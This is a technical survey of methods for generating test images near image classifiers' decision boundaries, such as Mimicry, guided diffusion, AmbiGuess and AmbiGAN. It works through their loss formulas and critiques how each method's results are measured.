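3. The program mixes the two codes layer by layer. If w₀ is the 5's code at one layer and w₁ the 6's, the mixed code there is κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁. Each layer has its own weight κ.
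4. The StyleGAN turns the mixed code into a picture, and the classifier scores it.
5. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the sets of weights that did best, recombines and alters them, and returns to step 3.

A weight of 1 at a layer keeps the 5's features there, and a weight of 0 replaces them with the 6's. Mimicry can therefore give a picture the shape of one object and the colours of another, which a single mixing weight cannot do. The search may also change its target if the scores indicate a nearer boundary.

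Mimicry judges each picture mainly by its confidence balance. If p₁ is the score of the original class and p₂ that of the rival,

confidence balance = |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

For the output (0.48, 0.42, 0.10), the balance is 0.06 / 0.90, or about 0.07. The best value is 0. (The paper's text describes higher values as better, but its formula gives lower values to closer scores.) Because the formula divides by the sum of the two scores, the same gap gives a higher balance when other classes have a larger share. If the two scores were 0.33 and 0.27, the gap would still be 0.06, but the balance would be 0.10.

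At an exact tie, the sum no longer matters. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) both have a balance of 0, although the classifier is torn between three classes in the second case. To evaluate finished pictures, the researchers used a stricter measure, the boundary distance. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between the classifier's output and an even split between the two classes. For (0.48, 0.42, 0.10), the distance from (0.5, 0.5, 0) is

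√(0.02² + 0.08² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.13

The three-way tie has a boundary distance of 0.37. With only two classes, boundary distance is √2 times the confusion distance from GASTeN.

Mimicry also rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones. With this reward, many of the final weights were close to 0 or 1, so the search was mostly swapping whole layers. Without the reward, the weights spread more evenly in a test on CIFAR-10. The reward compares weights, not pictures, so two different mixtures can still look almost the same.

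### Mimicry against SINVAD and DeepJanus

The researchers compared the three tools on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. They ran DeepJanus only on the first three because it has no input model for the others. Each tool searched for ten pictures per class, using at most 15,000 classifier predictions for each picture.

Mimicry's pictures were closest to the decision boundary on all five datasets. Its lead over SINVAD on MNIST could easily be chance (p = 0.283), but the other differences were statistically significant. Its lead over SINVAD was clearest on CIFAR-10. The researchers also counted pictures that had drifted to another boundary, meaning the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two.

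| Share that drifted | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – |

Both measures favour Mimicry because its search directly reduces the gap between the original class and a rival, while the other two tools look for a changed class close to the starting picture. If SINVAD alters a 5 until the classifier gives 0.50 to "3", 0.45 to "8" and 0.05 to "5", it has met its goal, but the picture counts as drifted in the table. The results therefore show that Mimicry is better at finding ties between a chosen class and its nearest rival, but not that it is better at finding a classifier's faults.

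The comparison also doesn't show how much of Mimicry's advantage comes from its search. Mimicry's MNIST generator has 21 million parameters and SINVAD's has 4 million, and nobody ran SINVAD's search on Mimicry's generator. This test would have been feasible, since Kang and colleagues say that SINVAD should work with any generative model that has a latent space. SINVAD also used little of its budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It makes smaller changes when it stops improving and eventually ends the search, and on these datasets it stopped as early as its rules allowed. A different stopping rule might have narrowed the gap.

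Because Mimicry aims at the second most likely class, its MNIST pictures covered a narrower range of rival classes than DeepJanus's. Some of DeepJanus's extra range may be useless, since a 7 and an 8 may have no sensible boundary between them. But a tester who wants to explore all of a digit's boundaries would have to make Mimicry aim at other classes as well. Human raters could recognise some class in most of Mimicry's pictures on every dataset.

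### Looking for ties or for mistakes

Many test generators look for misclassified inputs rather than inputs at the decision boundary. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical search, which minimises the expected class's score minus the highest other score and stops as soon as the difference is negative. Early on, this resembles a boundary search because the two scores must approach each other before they cross.

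Suppose the classifier's output for a picture is (0.48, 0.42, 0.10), with the original class first. An error search keeps going because the original class still leads, while a boundary search has nearly finished. If the next change gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the error search stops and reports a success, but the picture is now far worse for a boundary search because the classifier is confident again. Maryam and colleagues' program returns the picture with the lowest value in its final generation, so if several pictures cross the boundary at once, it returns the one that the classifier gets most confidently wrong.

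A tester has to know the right answer to call an output a mistake, but can identify a tie from the scores alone. Generators usually assume that an altered 5 is still a 5. If the changes have turned it into a good 6, then "6" is correct and the classifier has made no mistake. A tie doesn't show whether the picture is a clear 5, a clear 6 or something in between, so a person still has to look at it before anyone can call the tie a fault. Duan and colleagues similarly treat changed predictions as signs of an unstable classifier, not as definite errors.

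Some methods accept both misclassified inputs and near-ties between classes. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches a GAN's latent space and counts an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong or if its top two scores are closer than a set threshold. The resulting collection mixes confident mistakes with near-ties, so anyone using it to study low confidence needs to sort it first.

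### What black-box search gains and costs

Black-box methods use only the classifier's outputs. DeepJanus and Mimicry need only the scores, and SINVAD needs only the predicted class, so SINVAD could test a commercial service that returns only a label. GASTeN is not a black-box method because it needs gradients, which show how the score would change with each pixel. DeepDIG's autoencoders also need gradients, but its binary search does not.

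Black-box search can also work when some steps have no usable gradient. In the driving experiment, DeepJanus changed a road, ran a simulator and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. Calculating a gradient would have required differentiating the whole simulation.

Mimicry is only partly independent of the classifier's internals, because it relies on a StyleGAN trained on the same data as the classifier. A company that hides its model's weights may well hide its training data too. A tester could train the StyleGAN on similar pictures, but the search would then miss any part of the boundary that those pictures do not cover.

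The main drawback of searching without gradients is the number of trials. One gradient calculation shows how the score depends on all 400 numbers in SINVAD's MNIST code. Changing the numbers one at a time would take 400 extra predictions to get the same information. Evolutionary search avoids this by trying random changes and keeping those that help, but it wastes many predictions on changes that don't.

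Using all 15,000 allowed predictions, Mimicry took about 79 seconds per MNIST picture and 413 seconds per ImageNet picture. SINVAD took 3 and 8 seconds, respectively, for the same number of predictions. At its MNIST speed, Mimicry would need about six days to match the 6,613 near-boundary digits that one *GASTeNv2* generator produced in a single batch. But Mimicry can reuse the same StyleGAN for a new classifier without the retraining that GASTeN needs.

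The pictures stay realistic because the search is confined to what the generator can produce, not because the search is black-box. A gradient method can work within the same limits by adjusting the generator's input code instead of the pixels. This option matters most when the generator is slow. Maryam and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds to make an MNIST picture with an autoencoder and 961 milliseconds with a diffusion model, so generating 15,000 candidates one by one takes about four seconds with the autoencoder and four hours with the diffusion model.

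## How are diffusion models steered towards the decision boundary?

Guidance needs far fewer trials than a search to steer a diffusion model, because it uses the classifier's gradient while the image is being generated. Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) introduced classifier guidance to make images that clearly belong to a chosen class. Later researchers have used it for other goals, including making images that the classifier scores equally for two classes.

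### One guided denoising step

At each step, the diffusion model removes some of the noise from the current picture xₜ, which gives a proposal for the next one. The program also runs the classifier, computes a loss from its scores and calculates how that loss would change with each pixel. It then shifts the proposal a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

xₜ₋₁ = denoise(xₜ) − γ · ∇ℓ(f(xₜ))

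Here f is the classifier, ℓ the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the picture, and γ the guidance scale, which sets the size of the shift. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* to make ambiguous digits, with 50 denoising steps and γ = 0.1. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so one diffusion model can be used with many classifiers.

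The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. For a picture x and a class y,

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right, called the diffusion prior, comes from the diffusion model and moves the picture towards likely pictures in general. The second term comes from the classifier and moves the picture towards class y. To aim for something other than a class, researchers replace log p(y | x) with −ℓ.

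Most classifiers are trained only on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones can be unreliable. A common remedy is to estimate the clean image by subtracting all the predicted noise at once, then classify that estimate. Suppose a noisy pixel is 0.6 times its clean value plus 0.8 times the noise. If the pixel is 0.70 and the predicted noise is 0.50, the estimated clean value is (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.50) / 0.6 = 0.50. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) examines how this estimate affects the gradients of ordinary classifiers and proposes further ways to stabilise those gradients.

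### Uncertainty guidance and controversial guidance

Wei and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on MNIST, along with five ten-class digit classifiers whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.9%. They then guided the diffusion model with two losses.

Uncertainty guidance uses one classifier and a target that gives 0.5 to each of two digits, say "3" and "7". The loss is the cross-entropy between the target q and the classifier's scores p:

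ℓ = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

For scores of (0.5, 0.5), the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. For (0.9, 0.1), it is −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or about 1.20. The loss never falls below 0.69, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the target itself. It also rises when a third digit takes part of the score, reaching 0.92 for (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so it can be used with ten digits, unlike GASTeN's loss.

Controversial guidance uses two classifiers and adds up their cross-entropies, with a target of "3" at probability 1 for one classifier and "7" at probability 1 for the other. If each classifier gives 0.95 to its target digit, the loss is 0.10. If each gives 0.5 to both digits, the loss is 1.39. The guidance therefore favours pictures that the two classifiers confidently assign to different digits over pictures on which both have low confidence.

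A picture of this kind lies on the "3" side of one classifier's boundary and on the "7" side of the other's. It is in neither classifier's low-confidence region, although their average score is close to 0.5. Controversial guidance is therefore a good way to find overconfidence but a poor way to explore a single classifier's low-confidence region. If the picture is clearly a 3, the classifier that scores it as a 7 is confidently wrong, and if it could be either digit, both are overconfident.

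Guidance doesn't always reach its target, so Wei and colleagues filtered the results. They kept an uncertainty picture only if its top two scores were both above 0.4, and a controversial one only if both classifiers gave the intended digit a score above 0.9. Every picture also needed a score above 0.5 from another network, trained to predict how many people would call a picture a digit at all. They also added a penalty based on this network's score, s, to the guidance loss. As printed, the penalty is the larger of (1 − s)² and 0.5, so it stops changing once s passes 0.29. For a picture scoring between 0.29 and 0.5, the penalty would no longer help raise the score, even though the picture would still fail the filter.

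The final set had 10,000 pictures from each kind of guidance. Wei and colleagues asked people which digit they saw, and people disagreed about many of the pictures.

### Stress-test guidance for Stable Diffusion

Gomes and colleagues' stress-test guidance applies the same idea to photographs. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed code instead of the pixels. At each step, the program estimates the clean code, decodes it into a picture and runs the classifier, a vision transformer with 98% accuracy. The program then uses the gradient of the loss to shift the noisy code. A text prompt also steers the picture.

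The loss, KLDB, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the classifier's scores p to a target B on the decision boundary:

KLDB = Σ Bᵢ ln(Bᵢ / pᵢ)

If the target is an even split between golden retriever and Labrador, a picture that scores 0.48 for golden retriever and 0.42 for Labrador has a divergence of ½ ln(0.5 / 0.48) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.42) ≈ 0.11. A picture that scores 0.10 and 0.88 has a divergence of 0.52, and one that scores 0.5 for each breed has a divergence of 0.

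Nearly all of the 0.11 divergence comes from the 0.10 that the classifier gave to other breeds. If it had split its whole score between the two retrievers in the same proportion, the divergence would be 0.002. A tester who cares only about the balance between two classes could therefore reject good pictures by setting a strict limit on KLDB.

KLDB equals the cross-entropy in uncertainty guidance minus a constant (0.69 for an even split between two classes). Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the two losses would steer a given picture the same way. Gomes and colleagues change the generator and the kind of picture. Their poster shows how the method works but doesn't report how often it reaches the boundary, and it lists the work as under review. Inês Gomes's *Publications* page lists no paper on it.

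### What the diffusion prior adds, and where it gets in the way

Without a prior, a program can reach a tie in the classifier's scores by adding faint noise, as GASTeN's generator sometimes did. Wei and colleagues compared example pictures and found that those made without a prior were very noisy, those from a variational autoencoder were blurry and similar, and those from the guided diffusion model were clean and varied. The diffusion prior helps because each denoising step removes patterns that are unusual in real digits, including many that would change the classifier's scores without changing the digit.

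But the prior also moves pictures away from the boundary when few real pictures lie there. A one-dimensional example shows this. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) includes experiments on single numbers in two tight clusters, around −1 and 1. Suppose a calibrated classifier separates the clusters, and uncertainty guidance with weight w pushes samples towards 0, where the two classes tie. For a sample x on the positive side, the prior adds a penalty of (x − 1)² / 2 for leaving the cluster, and the guidance adds a penalty of about w · x for distance from the tie, if both are in the same units. The sum is lowest at x = 1 − w.

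With a weight of 0.5, the samples would gather around 0.5 and −0.5, where there are no real data but the classifier is still almost certain about the samples. With a weight of 1, the two clusters would merge into one centred on 0, but it would be as wide as each original cluster, so the classifier would still be confident about most of its samples. Weak guidance can therefore make a picture less realistic without making the classifier unsure.

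Digits are less cleanly separated than these clusters, and some pairs have more plausible shapes between them than others. Wei and colleagues targeted every pair equally often, but many more pictures passed the filter for 4 and 9 or for 8 and 9 than for 1 and 5 or 1 and 3. A 4 with a closed top looks like a 9, but no shape is obviously halfway between a 1 and a 5.

Diffusion models may also be weakest near the boundary. Zhao and Schwing found that ordinary guidance towards a class works by pushing pictures away from decision boundaries, where the classes are entangled and hard to learn. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a text-to-image model follow its prompt, also does this. It exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. If a tester uses the prompt "golden retriever" and also guides the picture towards a tie with "Labrador", the prompt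 may push the picture away from the boundary while the classifier pushes it towards the boundary.

Raising the guidance scale can overcome the prior, but it also makes the samples depend more on the classifier. In Zhao and Schwing's experiments, the classifier largely determined the result, and a misleading one could make the samples arbitrarily bad. No single scale suits every picture. When Dhariwal and Nichol raised the scale from 0 to 5.5 with the starting noise fixed, some pictures changed drastically and others hardly at all.

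*NatADiff* (2025) warns that injecting a classifier's gradient directly can produce the small, artificial changes of an ordinary adversarial attack. It instead guides the image towards the overlap between the true class and a rival class. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly combines a gradient towards a base class with one towards a target class, but it aims to reach sparse regions of the data, where a classifier is not necessarily unsure.

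### Pictures on which two classifiers differ

Guidance corrects a picture one step at a time. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) instead optimises the starting noise and the codes that represent the prompt. Its denoising procedure has no random steps, so the finished picture depends only on the noise and the codes. The program makes a picture, calculates how the loss depends on them, adjusts them and runs the diffusion model again. The classifier always receives a finished picture, which avoids unreliable gradients on noisy ones. Each adjustment requires a full run, forwards and backwards. The intermediate results don't fit in a graphics card's memory, so the program has to compute many of them again.

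To find pictures on which classifiers f and g differ, DiG-IN maximises f's score for a class minus g's score for the same class. Unlike controversial guidance, this objective doesn't specify which other class g should predict or whether g should be confident.

In one experiment, f was a vision transformer trained to withstand adversarial attacks and g was a standard one. Optimisation raised the score of a koala picture from 0.79 to 0.86 with f and lowered it from 0.96 to 0.00 with g. The koala kept its shape but now had a smooth, cartoon-like surface, which fits earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

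Another experiment compared a standard ImageNet classifier with a CLIP model, which matches pictures to the text of each class name. CLIP scored generated pictures of waffles at 1.00 for "waffle iron", while the standard classifier gave that class 0.01 or less. CLIP also gave spoons on wooden tables high scores for "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then looked up real photographs of both, and CLIP made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that the fault is in CLIP, not in the generated pictures, although a few examples can't show how common it is.

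Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. For the class "goblet", DiG-IN generated images of empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass.

### Control, cost and the intended category

Newer diffusion-based test generators mostly look for mistakes, not ties, so their designers have worked hard on keeping the intended category.

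HyNeA, the method in Weissl, Riccio and colleagues' *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), leaves the diffusion model frozen and attaches a second network that adjusts its internal signals. Earlier methods of this kind, such as ControlNet, train the second network on many pictures paired with control signals. HyNeA trains it afresh for each test picture and needs no such dataset:

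1. The diffusion model makes a picture that the classifier labels correctly.
2. The program computes a loss that adds the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class to the pixel distance from the original picture.
3. It adjusts the second network to lower this loss and makes the picture again.
4. It stops when the classifier's answer changes.

On ten ImageNet classes, Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the diffusion-based version of the search by Maryam and colleagues. The first three rows of the table are for a WideResNet, one of the three classifiers they tested.

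| Measure | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier evaluations per picture | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Seconds per picture | 94 | 109 | 206 |
| Share labelled outside the original top two classes | 0% | 52% | 84% |
| Share in which people still saw the original class | 79% | 29% | 46% |

HyNeA used a hundredth as many classifier evaluations as Mimicry but took only about a seventh less time, because each of its evaluations involves a full diffusion run and its gradient. Mimicry's GAN generates each picture much faster. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry would need about 1,150 seconds if it used a diffusion model instead.

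The comparison doesn't show that HyNeA is better at finding ties, because Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives, including the one that balances the top two scores, with HyNeA's loss. The human ratings come from only 20 people, whose agreement was fair at best, and GIFTbench supported just two of the ten classes. Still, the gap between 79% and 29% is unlikely to be due to chance. If HyNeA's loss targeted an even split between two classes instead of a wrong class, HyNeA would become a boundary method with the same control over the picture.

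RiskyDiff, from Yu, Zou and colleagues' *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2026), keeps generated images in the intended class partly by giving the diffusion model both the class name and an image code drawn from the typical range for that class. A small network first selects codes that are likely to cause classifier errors. During denoising, one gradient raises the classifier's loss on the intended class, and another raises the CLIP similarity between the image and the class name.

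On ImageNet, between 68% and 72% of RiskyDiff's pictures fooled the classifier they were made for, compared with 51% to 69% for an earlier method, AdvDiffuser. But some of AdvDiffuser's "cats" looked more like tigers, and a classifier that correctly labels such a picture "tiger" is counted as wrong. This could also inflate RiskyDiff's error rate, because Yu and colleagues didn't use a panel of raters to check the pictures' categories. They relied on examples and on the benefit of retraining on the pictures. CLIP can also misjudge the category, as the waffles showed.

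Another method changes the prompt and leaves the denoising alone. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) alter captions within a set range of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They generate pictures from the altered captions, check that the object is still present, and can repeat the process to make harder cases. This gives less direct control over a classifier's scores than a gradient does.

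### Traces of the generator

A generated picture can look real to people and still differ from photographs in ways that a network detects. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), networks trained on 50,000 real and 50,000 diffusion-generated pictures distinguished the two with over 99.5% accuracy, even though the diffusion models had low FID scores. The classifier under test may react to the same differences, so its low confidence in a picture halfway between two dog breeds could come partly from the generator rather than the mixture of breeds.

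*SABRE* (2026), a stress test for models that answer questions about pictures, includes a check of whether its questions are hard because the source pictures are generated. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 26% of the questions correctly on generated pictures and 30% on 20 cases built from real photographs. The similar results suggest that the generated source pictures were not the main difficulty. But six correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The real photographs also went through the same editing procedure, so any traces left by the editing would affect both sets.

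## How can ambiguous inputs be made without using the classifier under test?

GASTeN, guided diffusion and most search methods make pictures based on the output of the classifier under test. This suits a tester studying that one classifier, but works less well for a tester who wants pictures that are ambiguous in themselves, or who wants to compare several classifiers or supervisors on the same set. Three projects, Ambiguous-MNIST, AmbiGuess and AmbiGAN, have tried to make ambiguous pictures for these uses.

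### The circularity problem

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 digits, keeps the 1,000 on which network A has the highest entropy, and calls them ambiguous. This set, like any set chosen by one network's entropy, will include clear digits that A handles badly and miss ambiguous ones that A classifies with high confidence.

The tester then uses the set to compare two supervisors for A. One flags a picture when A's entropy is high, and the other flags it when an autoencoder cannot rebuild it well. The entropy supervisor will do very well, because the tester chose the pictures for their high entropy and left out the ones this supervisor would have missed.

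Weiss and colleagues call this kind of test circular. Selecting the pictures with a different network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because networks trained on the same digits often have low confidence on the same pictures. Their generator, AmbiGuess, therefore uses neither the classifier under test nor any uncertainty score that a supervisor might rely on.

### Ambiguous-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built Ambiguous-MNIST in 2021, as follows:

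1. A variational autoencoder mixes the codes of two MNIST digits and decodes the result.
2. Several ready-made digit classifiers score the picture, and a program draws labels at random from their scores. If the scores are 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9", about seven draws in ten give "4".
3. The program discards pictures on which the classifiers disagree strongly, in order to remove junk.
4. It selects from the rest so that each class keeps a wide range of entropies.

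Mukhoti and colleagues then discarded these classifiers and trained new ones. The new networks also had high entropy on the ambiguous pictures, whatever their architecture, so the pictures are hard for more than one model.

The selection can still favour some measures of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST, which combines Ambiguous-MNIST with ordinary digits, as the primary community standard for evaluating uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. These networks learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, so they can produce several predictions for one picture. According to the paper, a good network should have high entropy on Ambiguous-MNIST but almost no disagreement between its predictions. However, the dataset's makers had already removed the pictures that caused strong disagreement, which partly explains this result.

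Many of the pictures are not very ambiguous either. The dataset's software page, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, lists 6,000 different training pictures with ten labels each. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous inputs had an unambiguous label, presumably because all ten labels drawn for each were the same digit. If a picture is evenly split between two digits, the chance of ten identical labels is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. If the classifiers give one digit a probability of 0.95, the chance is about 60%. So for most of the 37%, the classifiers must have given one digit a high probability.

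This follows from the decision to keep a wide range of entropies, which may be useful in training. But a tester who treats the whole set as ambiguous will penalise a supervisor for correctly not flagging a clear digit.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people relabel 2,484 pictures from the set and 3,045 ordinary MNIST digits. About six people saw each picture and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits.

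| Measure | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which people's answers varied | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Average share of people unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |
| Pictures whose most likely label changed | about 3% | about 33% |

People clearly found the generated pictures harder. But the 80.5% counts every picture for which at least one person accepted a second digit as possible, so it is not the share that divided people evenly.

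The share of wrong labels in the full dataset is probably lower than 33%, because Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately chose easy, ambiguous and hard pictures. They counted a picture as hard if a small network's predictions repeatedly differed from its existing label, which tends to pick out pictures with wrong labels. This also explains why so many of the MNIST digits caused variation.

When Pavlovic and colleagues trained a small network on the original labels, its confidence was only weakly correlated (−0.10) with the share of people who were unsure about a picture. The correlation was −0.72 when they trained the same network design on people's answers, though this is partly because it had learned from those answers. Mixing the codes of two digits seems to produce pictures that people find hard, but the classifiers' scores are of little help in identifying them.

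### How AmbiGuess works

AmbiGuess trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so no third digit's cluster can lie between them.

It uses a regularised adversarial autoencoder, which adds a discriminator that looks at codes instead of pictures. Each code has two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. Before training, the researchers choose a target cluster for each class. In their example, the clusters are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1. Each round of training has three steps:

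1. The encoder and decoder learn to rebuild the digits.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish the codes of real digits from points drawn from the target clusters.
3. The encoder learns to fool the discriminator, which pushes the codes of each class into its own cluster.

After training, the area around (0, 0) is almost empty, and points there should decode into mixtures of the two digits.

The discriminator also provides the labels. It takes a point and a class, and its score is meant to approximate how likely the point is under that class's cluster. Dividing each of the two classes' scores by their sum gives the label's probabilities. If a point gets 0.30 for "0" and 0.20 for "7", its label is 0.6 for "0" and 0.4 for "7".

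Very few points meet AmbiGuess's limit of 0.25 on the difference between the two probabilities. For the example clusters, the ratio of the two densities at horizontal position x is e^(6x). The limit allows a ratio of at most 1.67, so x must lie between −0.085 and 0.085. That strip is 0.17 wide, about 3% of the 6-wide gap. The actual discriminator may produce a wider strip, but most points chosen at random from the whole gap would still fall outside it.

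AmbiGuess therefore divides the area between the clusters into a grid. It labels the centre of each cell and drops the cells whose centres are not ambiguous enough. For each remaining cell, it calculates how quickly the decoded picture changes as the point moves, and it draws more points from the cells with faster change, which helps to avoid thousands of near-copies. Each finished picture must then pass the limit on its own label.

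For more variety, Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of digits, 900 in total. They discarded any whose discriminator could easily distinguish real codes from target points, since this meant the clusters had not formed properly. The discriminator also had to label more than 90% of clear digits correctly. The remaining autoencoders produced 10,000 test pictures.

AmbiGuess avoids the circularity problem, but its labels still depend on a network's output, and they are the weakest part of the method. Almost no training codes lie between the clusters, so the discriminator has to extrapolate there, and the 90% check uses only clear digits. One generated picture looked like an ordinary 0 with a barely visible tilted line inside it. Because of the line, the discriminator gave "1" a high probability, although Weiss and colleagues thought most people would see a clear 0.

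Like GASTeN, AmbiGuess needs a separate model for each pair of classes, so covering every pair in a set of 1,000 classes would take 499,500 models. Weiss and colleagues argue that a tester needs only the pairs that people could plausibly confuse. For example, testing a vehicle classifier might require images that are ambiguous between a pick-up and an SUV, but not between an SUV and a bicycle.

### What the checks on AmbiGuess show

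Weiss and colleagues trained four types of network, either on ordinary MNIST digits alone or on a mixture of those digits and AmbiGuess pictures. They counted how often a network's top two classes for an AmbiGuess test picture were the two it was generated to resemble.

| Network | Trained on ordinary digits | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional | 46% | 98% |
| Fully connected | 43% | 86% |
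| DenseNet | 20% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 99% |
| Average | 32% | 95% |

The 95% means that nearly every picture contains a pattern that identifies its pair of digits. The networks learned this pattern from other pictures made in the same way, but people may not notice it or may not find it confusing. A faint trace of a second digit, like the line inside the 0, could be enough for the networks to identify the pair. Pavlovic and colleagues also found overlap between the training and test pictures, which could have raised the figure.

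Weiss, Gómez and Tonella explain in *Mnist-Ambiguous*, the page that accompanies the dataset, that a network that has never trained on ambiguous pictures will have both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about them. Training on the mixture removes most of the epistemic uncertainty. This helps with testing a supervisor for aleatoric uncertainty, but not with finding out what people see.

The 32% is well above the 2% expected from guessing a pair at random, so even networks trained only on ordinary digits often detect the intended pair. But for about two-thirds of the pictures, at least one of their top two classes is an unintended digit. The intended digits may be hard to make out, or the networks may react unpredictably to pictures unlike their training data. The second explanation probably accounts for much of this mismatch, since the simple convolutional network scored 46% and ResNet-50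 only 21%, although both classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly. People also know only ordinary digits, so their position is closer to that of these networks, though they may cope better with odd-looking pictures.

Weiss and colleagues concluded that AmbiGuess produces ambiguity better than Ambiguous-MNIST does. They based this mainly on results from networks trained on a mixture that included the dataset being tested. The results for networks trained only on ordinary digits are less favourable to AmbiGuess.

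| Measure | Training | AmbiGuess | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | Mixture | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Average entropy | Ordinary digits | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Official label among top two classes | Mixture | 98% | 91% |
| Official label among top two classes | Ordinary digits | 64% | 85% |

Without the special training, the difference in entropy almost disappears, and the official label is among the top two classes more often for Ambiguous-MNIST. This is expected because classifiers trained on ordinary digits supplied Ambiguous-MNIST's labels. Still, much of AmbiGuess's lead seems to come from what the networks learned from its training set.

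None of these figures measures whether people find the pictures ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues checked 300 random pictures themselves and judged only a few to be clearly unambiguous or invalid. But Pavlovic and colleagues left AmbiGuess out of their relabelling study because most of its pictures combined about half the pixels of one digit with half the pixels of another, which they did not consider naturally ambiguous.

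Weiss and colleagues chose several examples to show AmbiGuess's strengths, including a 0 combined with the top bar of a 7, with both digits clearly visible. A person might easily recognise this as a 0 and a 7 together. If asked for only one digit, people would probably give different answers, but this would not mean that they found the picture hard to read. A 3 whose connecting stroke has moved to the middle is different because a person has to choose between two readings of a single digit.

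The problem is worse for clothing. On the Fashion-MNIST version of AmbiGuess, classifiers trained on the mixture ranked the two intended classes highest for 87% of pictures, compared with 14% for those trained without it. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of these classes, and most of the pictures they describe are overlays of two items. They ran no experiment with human participants but called for one comparing ordinary datasets, AmbiGuess and other generators.

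### AmbiGAN and the average of fifty classifiers

AmbiGAN, by Teixeira and colleagues, keeps the GASTeNv2 loss but replaces the score of the classifier under test with the average score of fifty other classifiers. These differ in number of layers, size and starting weights, and they train on separate parts of the data. MNIST has nearly 12,000 training pictures of 8s and 9s, so an even split would leave about 240 for each classifier.

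The aim is what Teixeira and colleagues call universal ambiguity, where different models all give a picture equal scores for both classes. An average score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. The table shows three ways fifty classifiers could average 0.5 for "9". The last two columns split the ensemble's entropy of 1 bit using the formula given earlier.

| Scores for "9" | Average score | Classifiers scoring 0.4 to 0.6 | Average entropy | Disagreement |
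|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty at 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Thirty at 0.80, twenty at 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Half at 0.98, half at 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

A picture meets the definition of universal ambiguity only if all fifty classifiers score it at 0.50. When half the scores are 0.98 and half are 0.02, every classifier is almost certain, and if the picture has one correct class, half of them are wrong. AmbiGAN's loss is the same in all three cases. The average confusion distance (ACD) is also the same, because Teixeira and colleagues calculate it from the average score. Their ACD of 0.08 for 9s and 8s therefore shows that the fifty classifiers were close to balanced as a group, but it doesn't show that any one of them was unsure.

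A small change to the loss would fix this. If cᵢ is the score from classifier i and c̄ is the average score, then

average of (cᵢ − 0.5)² = (c̄ − 0.5)² + variance of the scores

AmbiGAN's loss uses only the first term on the right. The variance is 0 when all fifty classifiers output 0.50, and 0.23 when half output 0.98 and half output 0.02. Using the full expression would push the generator towards pictures that each classifier scores near 0.50. Alternatively, a program could discard pictures on which the classifiers disagree, as Mukhoti and colleagues did.

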